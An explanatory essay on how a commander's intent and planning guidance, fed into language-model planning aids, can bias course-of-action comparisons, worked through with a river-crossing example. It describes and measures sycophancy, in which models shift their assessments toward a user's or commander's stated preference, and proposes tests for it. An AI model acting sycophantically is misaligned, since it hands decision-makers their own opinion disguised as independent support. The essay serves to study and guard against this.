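# Commander's intent and planning guidance as leading input to AI planning aids

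## How commanders direct planning and where language models come in

Commander's intent and planning guidance are the directions a military commander gives a staff before and during the planning of an operation. The staff turns them into options, compares the options and writes an order. Some staffs now do part of this work with planning aids, which are software built on a language model. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. A planning aid needs the commander's directions as much as a human planner does, but they pose a problem because they often include an opinion about which plan is best.

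Suppose a brigade in a training exercise has to cross a river. After the staff's first briefing, the commander says that the force must be across by dawn on the third day, that nobody is to shell the town, and that the northern ford looks like the best place to cross. A planner pastes these remarks into a language model along with the intelligence summary and asks for a comparison of three crossing sites. The model returns two pages that rank the northern ford first, citing surprise and short approach roads, and give each of the other sites a paragraph, mostly about its risks. The recommendation may well be right, but a reader cannot tell from the text whether the ford ranked first because of the ground and the enemy or because the commander had already named it. The commander may mistake the recommendation for independent support and become more confident than the evidence justifies.

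US staffs already have the tools to do this. Oliverio (2026) reports in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* that the Defense Department added a version of ChatGPT to its GenAI.mil platform in August 2026, where Google's Gemini was already available. It is allowed to handle sensitive but unclassified material, so staffs could use it for an exercise like the river crossing but not for a secret war plan. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) describe Agent Network, a system more closely tied to operations. The Pentagon launched it in June 2026 to scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the results into options for commanders within seconds.

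### What the commander tells the staff

A course of action, or COA, is one possible way to accomplish the mission, described in enough detail for planners to compare it with others. The idea of crossing at the northern ford becomes a COA once planners add forces, timings and a purpose for each unit.

Commander's intent is a short statement of the operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. An older edition of the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Planning Process* defines it similarly and distinguishes it from guidance. Army usage is looser. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, defines intent by purpose and end state in one chapter but adds "initial key tasks" in another, and a key task can suggest a method.

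Planning guidance adds priorities, acceptable risk, preferred methods and limits. A limit is anything the guidance requires or forbids, such as the dawn deadline or the ban on shelling the town. US joint doctrine, which governs operations involving several services, calls this a limitation and divides it into constraints (things the force must do) and restraints (things it must not do). The Army handbook uses "constraint" for both, so a planning aid that takes in both joint and Army documents will receive one word with two meanings.

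If the commander had ordered the staff to develop the northern ford, it would be a directed COA. The commander only said that it looked best, so it is a preferred COA, meaning the staff knows of the preference but has no order to develop it. (Army texts also use "preferred COA" for the option the staff itself recommends at the end.) In speech, a preference can sound very much like an order, and doctrine only partly settles how far a staff may challenge such a remark.

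### The seven steps

The Army's standard planning method is the military decision-making process, or MDMP. Its seven steps are receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action (COA) development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval and orders production. The 2015 handbook follows an older field manual. The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has since replaced that manual's planning chapters but kept the same seven steps.

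The commander first gives guidance at receipt of mission, before the staff has analysed anything. This initial guidance is mostly procedural and covers how much time each stage gets, which movements may begin, and whether to shorten the process. Even procedural choices can narrow the plans considered, because a staff with less time develops fewer options. Some headquarters also begin with Army design methodology, a looser way of working out what the problem is. Their staff then enters the military decision-making process (MDMP) with an initial intent and an operational approach, meaning the broad actions that the commander expects to lead to the end state.

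Mission analysis has eighteen sub-steps in the handbook. The staff works out which tasks the higher headquarters' order contains or implies, lists constraints and assumptions, and studies the ground and the enemy. The commander runs a separate analysis at the same time and ideally meets key staff members informally before the formal briefing, so views about the solution can reach the staff while it is still defining the problem. The commander issues the initial intent and planning guidance after the briefing. According to the handbook, this guidance should outline "specific COAs the commander wants the staff to look at" and rule out any that the commander will not accept. The remark about the northern ford comes at this point, when the staff has analysed the problem but has no COAs to analyse yet.

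The evaluation criteria come next. These are the measures the staff will later use to rank the COAs. The executive officer, who runs the staff, usually proposes them and weights each one to reflect the commander's guidance, and the commander can then adjust both the criteria and the weights. The Center for Army Lessons Learned recommends settling the criteria this early to reduce bias, because nobody can then choose them after seeing which plan they favour. That protection is weaker when the commander already has a plan in mind. For example, suppose the staff scores two crossings from one to three, with three the best, on simplicity, manoeuvre and civil control. The northern ford scores 3, 1 and 2, and a southern bridge scores 1, 3 and 3. With equal weights, the bridge wins by seven to six. If simplicity counts double, the ford wins by nine to eight. A commander is entitled to put simplicity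 first, but nobody could tell from the weights alone whether that was the reason or whether they were chosen to help the ford.

In COA development the staff generates options, preferably by brainstorming. It starts from the decisive operation, the action around which the rest of the plan turns, and it takes that from the commander's guidance. All the options may therefore share a core that the commander picked. The staff then applies five screening criteria, each of which a COA passes or fails:

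- Suitable: it can accomplish the mission within the commander's intent and planning guidance.
- Feasible: the available time, space and resources are enough.
- Acceptable: the advantage is worth the cost and risk.
- Distinguishable: it differs significantly from the other COAs.
- Complete: it covers the main and supporting efforts from start to finish, with the tasks each involves.

Staffs judge suitability against the commander's guidance, so this criterion cannot show that the guidance is mistaken. A COA with an excellent crossing fails if the commander has ruled out the site. The handbook also warns staffs against developing one good COA among several throwaway COAs, weak options included only to make the favoured one appear to have had competition. After a briefing on the remaining COAs, the commander chooses or changes those that will go forward and gives more guidance, again before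 anyone has tested the COAs against an enemy.

That test is COA analysis, usually called wargaming. The staff plays through each COA as a cycle of action, reaction and counteraction. The intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries to win, while the executive officer acts as an unbiased controller. The Center for Army Lessons Learned tells participants not to let "their sense of what the commander wants" influence them, and to avoid drawing conclusions early and then collecting facts to support them. This advice suggests that the Center expected this influence to exist, but it doesn't show how strong the influence is.

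After wargaming, the staff compares the COAs against the evaluation criteria, often in a table of weighted scores like the one in the river example, and recommends one. If staff members disagree significantly, they should inform the commander. At COA approval, the commander may accept the recommendation, change it, reject all the COAs, or give the staff a different one, which the staff must wargame before reporting back. *Field Grade Tales From a Former OC/T* (From the Green Notebook, 2018), a former trainer's account, describes senior staff officers hoping that the commander will agree and not direct a new COA. A staff that hopes to avoid a new COA has a practical reason, besides deference, to recommend what the commander already likes. Once the commander decides, the staff produces orders that turn the decision into instructions for subordinate units.

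The joint process also has seven steps, according to The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, but the commander's view can take shape sooner. A course reading from the U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy, drawn from older joint doctrine, places the operational approach in the first step, before mission analysis. The Marine Corps uses six steps and calls the first problem framing. In the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, that step ends with the commander's intent and guidance for COA development, so Marine planners also have the commander's direction before they draft options.

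### How a language model uses its prompt

A model's prompt is everything it receives before it answers: the question, any attached documents, the earlier conversation, and usually some standing instructions from whoever built the tool. The software joins all of this into one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the sequence the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. Written out, each step estimates

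p(next token | prompt, answer so far)

and two pages on river crossings take more than a thousand such steps.

Within the model, a mechanism called attention lets each position in the sequence draw on every earlier position, more heavily on some than on others. Nothing in this mechanism walls off orders in the prompt from opinions. Developers mark which text comes from the tool's builder and which from the user, and they train models to treat the two differently, but both remain in the same sequence. The remark about the northern ford is therefore still available when the model describes the current at the southern bridge, estimates losses or decides how many drawbacks to list. Whether the remark affects those parts of the answer depends on patterns learned in training, which a planner cannot identify from the finished answer.

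Once the model has written "the northern ford is the best option", the rest of its output will also tend to fit that sentence. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, which helps because the conclusion no longer comes first. But the reasoning starts from the same prompt, which includes the commander's remark, so the remark can still influence it.

The way language models are trained adds a more specific reason for concern. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers adjust it using ratings. People, or models that imitate their judgements, compare possible answers, and the training makes the kinds of answers they rate higher more likely. If raters tend to like answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree with users. This tendency to fit answers to what the user seems to believe or want is called sycophancy, and experiments have found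 it in many general-purpose models.

A model is being sycophantic if it rates a ford more highly when the only new thing in the prompt is that the commander likes the ford. Many other changes in its answers have nothing to do with sycophancy. If the commander adds that engineers measured the ford yesterday and found it shallow, the model should rate the ford more highly. If the commander forbids shelling the town and the model drops a plan that depends on shelling it, the model has obeyed a limit.

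A language model is easier to manage than a human staff in one respect, because a planner can withhold the commander's preferences from it. Officers who sat through the briefing cannot forget what the commander favoured. But commanders tend to give limits and preferences together, sometimes in one sentence, so a planner who leaves out the whole paragraph also leaves out limits such as a dawn deadline.

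### Which planning tasks a preference could bend

This matters more for tasks that take a lot of judgement, such as deciding whether a tired battalion can hold a bridgehead, than for tasks that take little, such as copying a deadline out of an order.

| Task for the planning aid | Judgement involved | Room for a stated preference to bend the result |
|---|---|---|
| Extract stated tasks and limits from an order | Very little | Small |
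| Infer unstated tasks and list assumptions | What the mission requires and what is likely to be true | Moderate |
| Draft COAs | Which alternatives to develop, and how fully | Large |
| Screen COAs | Whether forces suffice and the risk is worth taking | Large |
| Wargame a COA | What a capable enemy would do | Large |
| Score and compare COAs | Scores, weights and which drawbacks to mention | Large |
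| Write the order | Wording and consistency, once the commander has decided | Small |

Extraction is also the easiest task to check, since a planner can compare the model's list with the order. Assumptions are harder. The Center for Army Lessons Learned accepts an assumption only if it is likely to be true and planning cannot continue without it. If the prompt names the northern ford as the favoured site, a model could list "the ford will stay passable" as an assumption when it should be a question for the engineers. Worse, the model could rely on the ford staying passable without listing it.

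Screening COAs requires judgement. To assess feasibility, planners compare the ratio of friendly to enemy forces with historical minimums, such as three to one for an attack on a prepared defence, and then adjust for intangibles like morale and training. These adjustments can allow a COA to pass even if it falls short on numbers. There is no standard value for them, so a generous adjustment for the favoured plan and a strict one for its rivals would both look like professional judgement. Similar bias can enter wargaming through the enemy's moves. A human staff assigns the enemy to an officer whose job is to win, but a single model that plays both sides, with the commander's choice in its prompt, could produce an enemy that reacts late at the northern ford and promptly everywhere else.

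The commander has already chosen by the time the order is drafted, so the draft should follow that choice. The commander's preference can do damage in the earlier tasks, and it easily carries over from one to the next. If a planner does them all in one conversation, the guidance pasted in on the first day so that the model could extract the deadline is still in the prompt when the model scores the crossings.

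## What planning doctrine lets a commander fix in advance

Planners need to know how firmly each part of a commander's guidance binds them, whether they do the work themselves or give it to a language model. Doctrine, a military's official teaching on how to plan and fight, specifies this only partly. The main US joint source is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* (JP 5-0). The Joint Chiefs' *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart of publications in force, still showed it as the senior joint publication on planning in March 2025.

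Under JP 5-0, the commander refines the planning guidance after mission analysis and may include "preliminary decisions" in it. The guidance can be broad, which leaves the staff to find its own options, or very explicit. Either way, its elements are "tentative only". A preliminary decision therefore directs the staff's work, but the commander may change it as the staff learns more.

Giving both firm and tentative guidance is a sensible way to run a headquarters, but the distinction is hard to carry over into a prompt. "Cross at the northern ford" reads the same whether the commander has settled the matter or is thinking aloud. Officers who were at the briefing may remember the tone, and they can ask. If the planner leaves the word "tentative" out of the prompt, the model has no other source for that information.

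### From broad directions to a single plan

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) sets out what a commander should settle before the staff develops its own COAs. It deals mainly with large headquarters that run whole campaigns, though much of it also applies to smaller ones. The commander names the enemy actions to plan against, sets the criteria for developing and selecting COAs, and broadly describes the COAs the staff should develop. If the situation is urgent enough, the commander tells the staff to develop only one. How much detail the commander gives depends on the mission, the time available and the experience of the staff.

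The commander makes several choices before the staff develops courses of action (COAs). During mission analysis, the staff works out an operations design, which outlines the whole operation. The design consists largely of decisive conditions, which are situations the force must bring about to reach its objectives, arranged along lines of operation that show their order. The staff discusses alternatives with the commander, who picks the lines and conditions. NATO then encourages originality in COA development, as long as the COAs stay within the commander's intent and this design.

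If the design for the river crossing includes "a bridgehead north of the town" as a decisive condition, it favours the northern ford without naming it. A planner who deleted every sentence containing the word "ford" from the guidance would leave much of the commander's preference in place.

Even the intent can go beyond purpose and end state to include a choice of method. NATO expects it to cover, at a minimum, the purpose of the main activities, the risks the commander will and will not accept, the link to higher objectives, and whether the main activities happen together or one after another. The last of these limits the choice of method, because if the intent calls for simultaneous crossings, planners cannot put all the engineers at one site.

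A commander fixes the most in advance by ordering the staff to develop only one COA. Army doctrine has allowed this since at least the 1997 manual for commanders who are very short of time. The goal is an acceptable plan in the time available, even if a better one exists. Later Army guidance describes this as the fastest way to produce a plan, but reserves it for when time is severely limited. It also warns that detailed guidance in general helps the staff finish sooner but makes them more likely to overlook something that matters in execution.

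When the commander directs a COA, the staff can still check whether it will work, but they have no evidence that it is better than another. A planning aid asked to "compare options" would then have to invent alternatives to a choice the commander has already made, and these would very likely be throwaway COAs. It would be more useful to ask the model what could make the directed COA fail.

The U.S. Army's basic planning sequence has changed little since 1997. The cover of that year's manual, *Staff Organization and Operations* (FM 101-5), shows the same seven steps as the 2022 manual. The larger change was the design methodology that some headquarters use before those steps. The Army introduced it in a revision of its planning manual, FM 5-0, that followed its 2008 operations manual. The commander's view of the solution can therefore take shape earlier than the 1997 sequence suggests.

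### How fit with the guidance comes to count as merit

In JP 5-0, a good COA stays within the commander's guidance. NATO builds the same idea into its test of suitability, which asks whether the COA accomplishes the mission and also whether it complies with the planning guidance. Marine Corps planning doctrine pairs the same two questions, and the Army handbook's definition of "suitable" is close to it. In each case the test has this form:

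suitable = accomplishes the mission AND complies with the guidance

Suppose the guidance tells the staff to cross at the northern ford. Any plan that uses the ford meets that part of the guidance, even if nobody has measured the depth of the water, and a plan that uses the southern bridge fails it, however well it would work. If the commander only asks the staff to look at the ford, both plans can comply, but the ford still has an advantage because it is guaranteed a place among the options, while somebody has to think of the bridge and argue for developing it.

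The reasoning becomes circular if the staff then gives suitability as a reason to choose the ford, because suitability here means that the plan fits the guidance, and the guidance already specified the ford.

The compliance test is still useful. A commander has the authority to exclude a plan, and the test keeps the staff from spending a day on one the commander will never approve. But passing it is not evidence that the plan would succeed. Whether the plan would accomplish the mission is a separate question that depends on the river and the enemy, as do the tests of feasibility and acceptability. If the ford is too deep for the brigade's vehicles, the plan fails even though the commander suggested it.

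The test also keeps some options from the commander. Under NATO's procedure, the staff adjusts or rejects any COA that fails one of the tests, and presents none that still fail. Suppose a crossing at the southern bridge would halve the expected losses but finish at noon on the third day instead of dawn. The staff drops it because it misses the deadline. That is the right result if dawn matters because another brigade attacks then. But if the commander chose dawn as a reasonable target, the lives saved might have justified a six-hour delay, and the commander never learns that the option existed.

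A human staff can get around this informally, for example by mentioning to the commander that the bridge would work with a little more time. If a model screens a list of COAs and returns only those that pass, the commander won't learn of such an option unless the planner also asks for the rejected COAs and why each failed.

The commander gives input again when the staff presents its draft COAs for review. NATO says this review is meant to ensure that the drafts "meet expectations". It comes before any detailed analysis, as in the Army process.

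It also enters through the selection criteria, which the commander sets to guide the development of COAs and the staff later uses to compare them. NATO accepts that all the COAs should therefore meet the criteria and will differ only in how well they do so. The choice of criteria can favour the ford, as the weights can in the river example.

So a report could truthfully state that the ford plan passed the suitability test, met the commander's expectations and scored highest on the selection criteria. These results could all come from one opinion the commander formed on the first day. A language model writing up the comparison would have all of this in its source material and could easily present the results as three separate reasons to choose the plan.

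### What doctrine's checks need from the staff

Doctrine contains several checks on a bad idea in the commander's guidance. All of them depend, some more than others, on someone on the staff looking at the problem independently of the commander.

Assumptions fill gaps in what the staff knows. NATO applies much the same tests to them as those in the Army handbook, and forbids the staff to assume away a critical problem, for example by crediting its own forces with unrealistic abilities. Each assumption may be a source of risk, which the staff checks against the risks it has already identified. If an assumption turns out to be false, the staff needs to plan a branch, an alternative for that case.

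For the northern ford, the staff would record the risk of rain upstream and prepare another crossing. But a staff, like a model, can rely on the ford without listing it as an assumption, because a settled choice doesn't seem uncertain. Someone also has to inspect the river. A model can suggest that engineers measure the ford, but the commander's remark doesn't show whether they already have.

Setting the evaluation criteria early gives less protection when the commander already favours a plan, as the river example showed. NATO wants the staff to try to use the same criteria and weights for every COA, but it lets the commander change the criteria after seeing the drafts. It then considers it critical for the planning group to review the criteria and discuss them with the commander as necessary. That discussion is the real safeguard, and it depends on an officer being willing to ask why, for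 example, the weight given to simplicity has doubled.

A comparison of COAs against the enemy's options is less dependent on what the commander likes. NATO asks the staff to rate how each COA coped with the enemy's most likely and most dangerous actions, including the costs and risks in each combination, and to recommend the COA with the highest probability of success within acceptable risk and cost. Suppose the enemy will either hold back, which the staff thinks 70% likely, or counterattack at once. The staff gives the ford plan an 80% chance of success if the enemy holds back but only 20% against a counterattack. It gives the bridge plan 70% and 60%. The overall chances of success are:

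Ford: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

Bridge: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.67

The bridge comes out slightly ahead, but if the staff examines only the more likely case, the ford wins by 80% to 70%. Real staffs seldom have numbers this precise, and NATO does not ask for them in this form, but the choice of which enemy actions to examine can reverse a ranking just as easily when the staff rates options in words.

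The commander also influences that choice, because the guidance specifies which enemy actions the staff should consider. Before that, the intelligence staff estimates what the enemy could do, and the commander approves the most likely and most dangerous enemy COAs in broad terms. The check therefore depends on intelligence officers reporting a dangerous counterattack even when it spoils a plan the commander likes. If a planner gives a model only the enemy actions named in the guidance, the model starts from a list the commander has already narrowed.

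Wargaming is the strongest of these checks because it tests the plan against an opponent, but NATO treats it mainly as a way to develop and improve courses of action and to help the commander and staff picture the operation. Its results neither validate nor invalidate a course of action, and the staff should read them as information about risk and opportunity. If the plan to cross at the northern ford survives a wargame, that is therefore only weak support for choosing the ford, especially if nobody wargamed the bridge against the same enemy.

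Wargaming can take a lot of time and people, so NATO recommends it "whenever time permits". A commander directs a single COA because time is short, so the staff is most likely to cut back on wargaming when it has no other COA to compare. Wargaming also depends on an enemy player who is willing to embarrass the commander.

JP 5-0 also allows separate teams to develop COAs in parallel, which makes it less likely that one forceful planner shapes every option. But if the teams all receive the same guidance, the commander can still influence all of their COAs. If three teams each propose a northern crossing, they may have reached that answer separately, or the same sentence in the guidance may have led them all to it.

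The last safeguard is the commander's freedom to revise the guidance, which makes it "tentative only" in practice. Under NATO's process, the commander can change course when reviewing draft COAs and again at the decision, where the choices include merging COAs or ordering a new one. The commander should also explain the reasons for the final choice and the risks they are accepting. The staff can then check whether the reasons match the analysis, though only after the decision has been made.

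Revision only helps if the commander has a reason to revise. The staff can supply one if it finds that the ford is too deep, but after two days spent improving the ford plan, it may have found no problems because it never looked for any. Similarly, if a planner uses a model to polish the preferred plan, the output gives the commander no new reason to reconsider, and fluent text supporting the plan may make the tentative decision feel final.

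None of these checks can bind a determined commander. On *Joint Doctrine Home*, the official web page for US joint publications, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe doctrine as official advice but state that "the judgment of the commander is paramount in all situations". A commander may skip the comparison, drop a criterion or overrule the recommendation, and take responsibility for the result. That makes it more important that the staff's advice is what it appears to be, because a commander who overrules a critical assessment at least knows the objections.

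### Why a staff cannot plan without guidance

Doctrine has commanders give guidance before the staff makes a recommendation, for good reasons. If the commander instead gave the staff or the model only the order from higher headquarters and stayed silent until the recommendation arrived, nobody could accuse the analysis of following the commander's lead.

The staff might solve the wrong problem. If it is told only to get the brigade across the river, it could produce an excellent plan that takes five days, or one that begins by shelling the town. Both would accomplish the mission as written. When the U.S. Army added design to its planning manual, the foreword used a remark it credited to Einstein about spending 59 minutes of an hour defining the problem and one minute solving it. The proportions are exaggerated, but a plan that solves the wrong problem has no value, however carefully the staff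 compares it with others.

The staff also needs some decisions that are the commander's to make. Studying the ground cannot establish how many casualties are acceptable for a dawn crossing, or whether keeping the town intact matters more than speed. NATO requires the recommended COA to stay within the commander's attitude to risk and within acceptable human, material and financial costs. If the commander gives no guidance on these, the plan must rely on values supplied by the staff or the model, and those values may not be disclosed. A model that ranks three crossings without being given the acceptable level of risk still weighs risk against speed, using weights that no commander chose.

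Other guidance passes on limits that the commander did not set. NATO lists international law, treaties, the mandate for the operation and the restrictions that nations place on their own troops, along with limits imposed by the available time, space and forces. A staff could look up many of these, but it would lose time and might miss one. The risk of missing one is greater with a model, because its plan may not account for a treaty or national restriction that nobody includes in the prompt.

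Limited time is another reason to narrow the search early. Where headquarters plan one after another, NATO wants each to use no more than a third of the available time to reach the commander's decision, so that the units below it can plan and prepare. If sixty hours remain before the crossing, the brigade headquarters has at most twenty. It cannot develop every possible crossing in that time, and a commander with long experience of rivers can usefully rule some out. A language model could draft many more options in twenty hours than the staff could, which weakens this argument. The argument still has some force because officers have to check the drafts and the engineers can only visit so many sites.

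NATO sends the guidance to subordinate commanders as well as to the staff, so that subordinate units can start their own planning. If the battalions know that the commander is thinking of the northern ford and have started moving bridging equipment towards it, the brigade staff will soon learn of the preference. The movement also changes the comparison of options, because the ford is now quicker to use than it was the day before. The preference has then changed the situation itself, and an assessment that ignored it would be wrong.

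The commander's description of the COAs they want may contain information as well as opinion, though it seems the easiest part to withhold because the purpose, limits and acceptable risk can all be stated without it. NATO suggests that the commander and key staff visit the area where the force will operate, if they can, to understand it first-hand. A commander who has seen the river may prefer the northern ford because the far bank is firm there and soft everywhere else. If the planner deletes the remark about the ford, the information about the bank is lost too, unless somebody has asked the commander for the reason and recorded it separately.

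## Where a constraint ends and leading framing begins

When a commander says they prefer the northern ford because the far bank is firm there, the staff hears both a preference and a fact. Engineers can check whether the bank is firm, but not the preference, which nobody has a duty to obey. Planners need to know what a commander can settle by saying it before they decide how a planning aid should treat each part of the guidance.

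### Authority over action and authority over belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates practical authority from theoretical authority. A practical authority issues directives, which give people reasons to act. A theoretical authority, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, offers judgements that give people reasons to believe something. A commander has practical authority over the brigade, so an order to take the town by dawn makes dawn the deadline. But the commander's statement that the enemy has only one platoon at the ford may be wrong.

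Most theorists hold that a legitimate order is a reason to act whatever its content, because the reason comes from who gave it. Many also follow the legal philosopher Joseph Raz in thinking that an order pre-empts some other reasons, meaning that it replaces them instead of being weighed alongside them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a manager's instruction overrides an employee's view that some other task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the objection that the task is dangerous or immoral. A brigade commander has more authority than a manager, since it includes ordering soldiers into danger, but it doesn't cover unlawful orders or settle factual questions such as how deep a river is.

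An order also leaves people free to think as much as they like about the reasons it bars them from acting on. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, finds this in Raz's account. If the commander forbids the southern bridge, no course of action (COA) may use it, but an officer can still work out that the bridge would be faster and tell the commander. A planning aid could do the same in a note kept apart from the COAs.

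Philosophers disagree about how far this applies to belief. Raz thinks it does, because a person benefits from expert advice only by letting it replace their own assessment. McMyler doubts it. Raz defines a pre-emptive reason as a reason not to act on certain other reasons, and there seem to be no such second-order reasons for belief. According to *Theoretical Anarchism* (2014), most epistemologists at least tacitly deny that anyone has authority over belief comparable to authority over action. Himma, in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that nobody needs Raz's exclusionary reasons to deliberate well, even about action.

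Planners probably don't need to settle these disputes. If Raz is right, the staff should defer about the river to whoever knows most about it, usually the engineers who measured it. The staff must still obey the ban on the bridge if Himma is right, whatever the best explanation of why. None of these philosophers was writing about military staffs, so applying the distinction to a brigade is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

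### Six remarks about a river

Suppose the commander in the river example gives this guidance: "Take the east-bank town by dawn. Do not use the southern bridge. I accept risk on the flank. Speed matters most. The enemy holds the north weakly. I like the northern crossing." A third possible crossing site is in the centre. The classification below applies the distinction between the two kinds of authority and does not come from doctrine.

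| Remark | What kind of statement it is | What a model should do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Take the east-bank town by dawn | An aim and a deadline | Plan to meet it, and report by how much any COA would miss it |
| Do not use the southern bridge | A limit | Keep the bridge out of every COA |
| I accept risk on the flank | Acceptable risk | Allow COAs that expose the flank, and estimate the danger in full |
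| Speed matters most | A priority with no stated weight | Favour faster COAs, and state how much weight speed received |
| The enemy holds the north weakly | A factual claim | Check it against the intelligence, and list it as an assumption if nothing confirms it |
| I like the northern crossing | A preference | Leave it out of the assessment |

If the staff puts the chance of an attack on the flank at one in five, it is still one in five after the commander accepts the risk. The acceptance only means that this danger no longer disqualifies a plan. A model could easily misapply the commander's remark by treating the accepted risk as a small one and barely mentioning it.

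A commander can require the brigade to be in the town by dawn but cannot make that possible. If no COA gets the brigade there in time, the model should report this instead of shortening its estimate of the crossing time.

The remark about the enemy could add important information or none. The commander may have read a patrol report that the model hasn't seen, in which case the planner should add the report to the prompt. Or the commander may be repeating the intelligence summary that the planner has already pasted in, and a model that counts both as evidence will overstate how certain the information is. Until someone finds out where the remark came from, the model should treat it as a report from an unknown source.

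A planner can express a preference indirectly, by asking the model to "explain why the northern crossing is best" or by describing that site in a page and the others in a line each. Both choices favor the northern site without giving a reason, so they are leading framing, as is saying "I like the northern crossing". A remark that mixes a preference with a fact, like the one about the firm bank, has to be split into those two parts.

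### A test for leading framing

The same sorting can be written as a test. Let c be the fixed content of the guidance: aims, limits, acceptable risk and priorities. Let p be the preference, including any leading wording, and let e be the evidence, including factual claims from the commander along with whatever supports them. Write M(i; c, p, e) for the merit that the planning aid assigns to COA i, which might be a score or an estimated chance of success. The aid passes if, for every COA and any two preferences p and p′,

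M(i; c, p, e) = M(i; c, p′, e)

In words, if the limits and the evidence stay the same, a plan should not look better or worse because the commander likes a different one. Where the two sides differ, the difference measures the framing. With p₀ standing for guidance that states no preference, the leading effect on COA i is

L(i) = M(i; c, p, e) − M(i; c, p₀, e)

Suppose that without the remark about liking the north, a model gives the northern crossing a 55% chance of success and the central one 60%. With the remark, it gives them 63% and 54%. The leading effect is +8 points for the north and −6 for the centre, which turns a five-point lead for the centre into a nine-point lead for the north. A planner who looked only at the northern plan would have missed the centre's six-point drop, almost half of the 14-point swing.

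Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a planner would have to run each version several times and compare averages. A model told to be tough on the commander's ideas may also mark the north down just because the commander favors it, which fails the test as surely as marking it up for that reason.

Forensic scientists have drawn a very similar line. In the National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, a fingerprint examiner uses physical evidence E to compare two propositions, P (the suspect left the print) and NP (someone else did). Information is task-relevant only if it could help the examiner judge p(E | P) or p(E | NP), the probability of seeing that evidence under each proposition. The surface the print came from is relevant because a curved surface distorts prints. A confession makes P more likely, but it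 is irrelevant to the comparison because it doesn't affect how similar the two prints should look if P is true.

Engineers who take soundings at the northern crossing site need to know if someone upstream has just opened a sluice, because that changes what a depth reading means. They don't need to know that the commander likes the site, because a sound crossing should give shallow readings no matter who likes it.

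The comparison with fingerprints is imperfect. An examiner has a designated item and an accepted method, while a planning staff has a pile of reports and its own judgement, so staffs will argue more about what counts as relevant. Even forensic scientists dispute the definition. *Reply*, a letter from researchers with reservations about it, points out that the subcommittee behind it was not unanimous and rejects the idea that laboratories everywhere have adopted it.

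Passing the test is not enough, since a model that ignored the entire prompt would also pass. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, show that this is a practical worry. They gave models factual questions along with an assertion that contradicted the model's own answer, sometimes from the user and sometimes from a source described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, because it adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet 5. But it also adopted the trustworthy source's answer only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5, even though changing the answer would have corrected a mistake on half of the questions. A planning aid therefore also needs a second check, which holds p constant, moves the deadline from dawn to noon or adds a sounding that shows deep water, and tests whether the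 assessment moves in the right direction.

The size of the measured effect also depends on the baseline. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measure sycophancy by comparing three versions of a prompt: one with no opinion, one where an unnamed third party predicts an outcome, and one where the user predicts it. They treat the shift between the first two mainly as a response to information, and look for sycophancy in any further shift when the opinion is the user's. If a model rates the northern crossing at 55% with no opinion, 59% when another officer likes it and 63% when the user does, only the last four points would count as the extra effect of the user, while the leading effect as defined above is the full eight.

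The stricter baseline suits planning because commanders already know their own views, while another officer's view might be new to them. There is also a practical reason. The person typing is usually a planner, so the commander appears in the prompt as a third party, which is unlikely to protect the assessment. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed a false claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it was the user's own belief, and "the brigade commander thinks" sounds credible.

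### When the preference is itself evidence

A commander who has spent twenty years crossing rivers may have good judgement about crossing sites without being able to explain all of it, and it would be unwise to ignore that judgement when estimating the best site. Atwell and colleagues accept that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence. Shapira and colleagues interpret sycophancy about facts as giving that evidence too much weight. In their tests, models followed a user's false belief about as often when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would see it, which is hard to explain as an attempt to please the user. If that interpretation is right, a good model should shift a little towards the commander's choice, and a test that demands no shift is too strict.

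This objection would hold if the planning aid made the decision, but it fails when the aid reports to the commander, because the commander will then count the same opinion twice.

Take the north and the centre as the only two sites, equally likely to be the better one before anybody speaks. Suppose the commander's preference is right 60% of the time. The odds that the north is better, given that the commander likes it, are

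0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 to 1

which is 60%. Now the planning aid recommends the north as well, but only because it repeats whatever the commander favours. It would have agreed wherever the better site was, so its agreement carries no information and the odds should stay at 1.5 to 1. If the commander instead reads the aid as a second, independent source that is also right 60% of the time, the odds become

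1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1

or 69%. The extra nine points come from nothing. A second echo, perhaps a staff paper based on the same output, would take the odds to about 3.4 to 1, or 77%.

Copying can even make the aid more accurate. An aid that would pick the better site 55% of the time by itself can reach 60% by repeating a commander who is right that often, but the commander then learns nothing new from it. Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, calls the forensic version the criminalist's paradox. A fingerprint analyst can't decide whether a smudged print matches, hears that the suspect has confessed to touching the object, and reports a match. The analyst is now more likely to be right. But the jury also hears about the confession, takes the match as separate support, and gives the two together more weight than they deserve.

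According to Thompson, a reported match is weaker evidence the more often the analyst would report one for two different people's prints. If knowing about the confession raises that rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the match loses 90% of its value as evidence, other things being equal. The remedy is for whoever makes the final decision to weigh everything, including the confession, while an adviser who supplies one piece of evidence considers only that piece. Under this division, the commander, not the planning aid, should apply the commander's experience, and leaving the commander's preference out of the prompt does not remove it from the decision.

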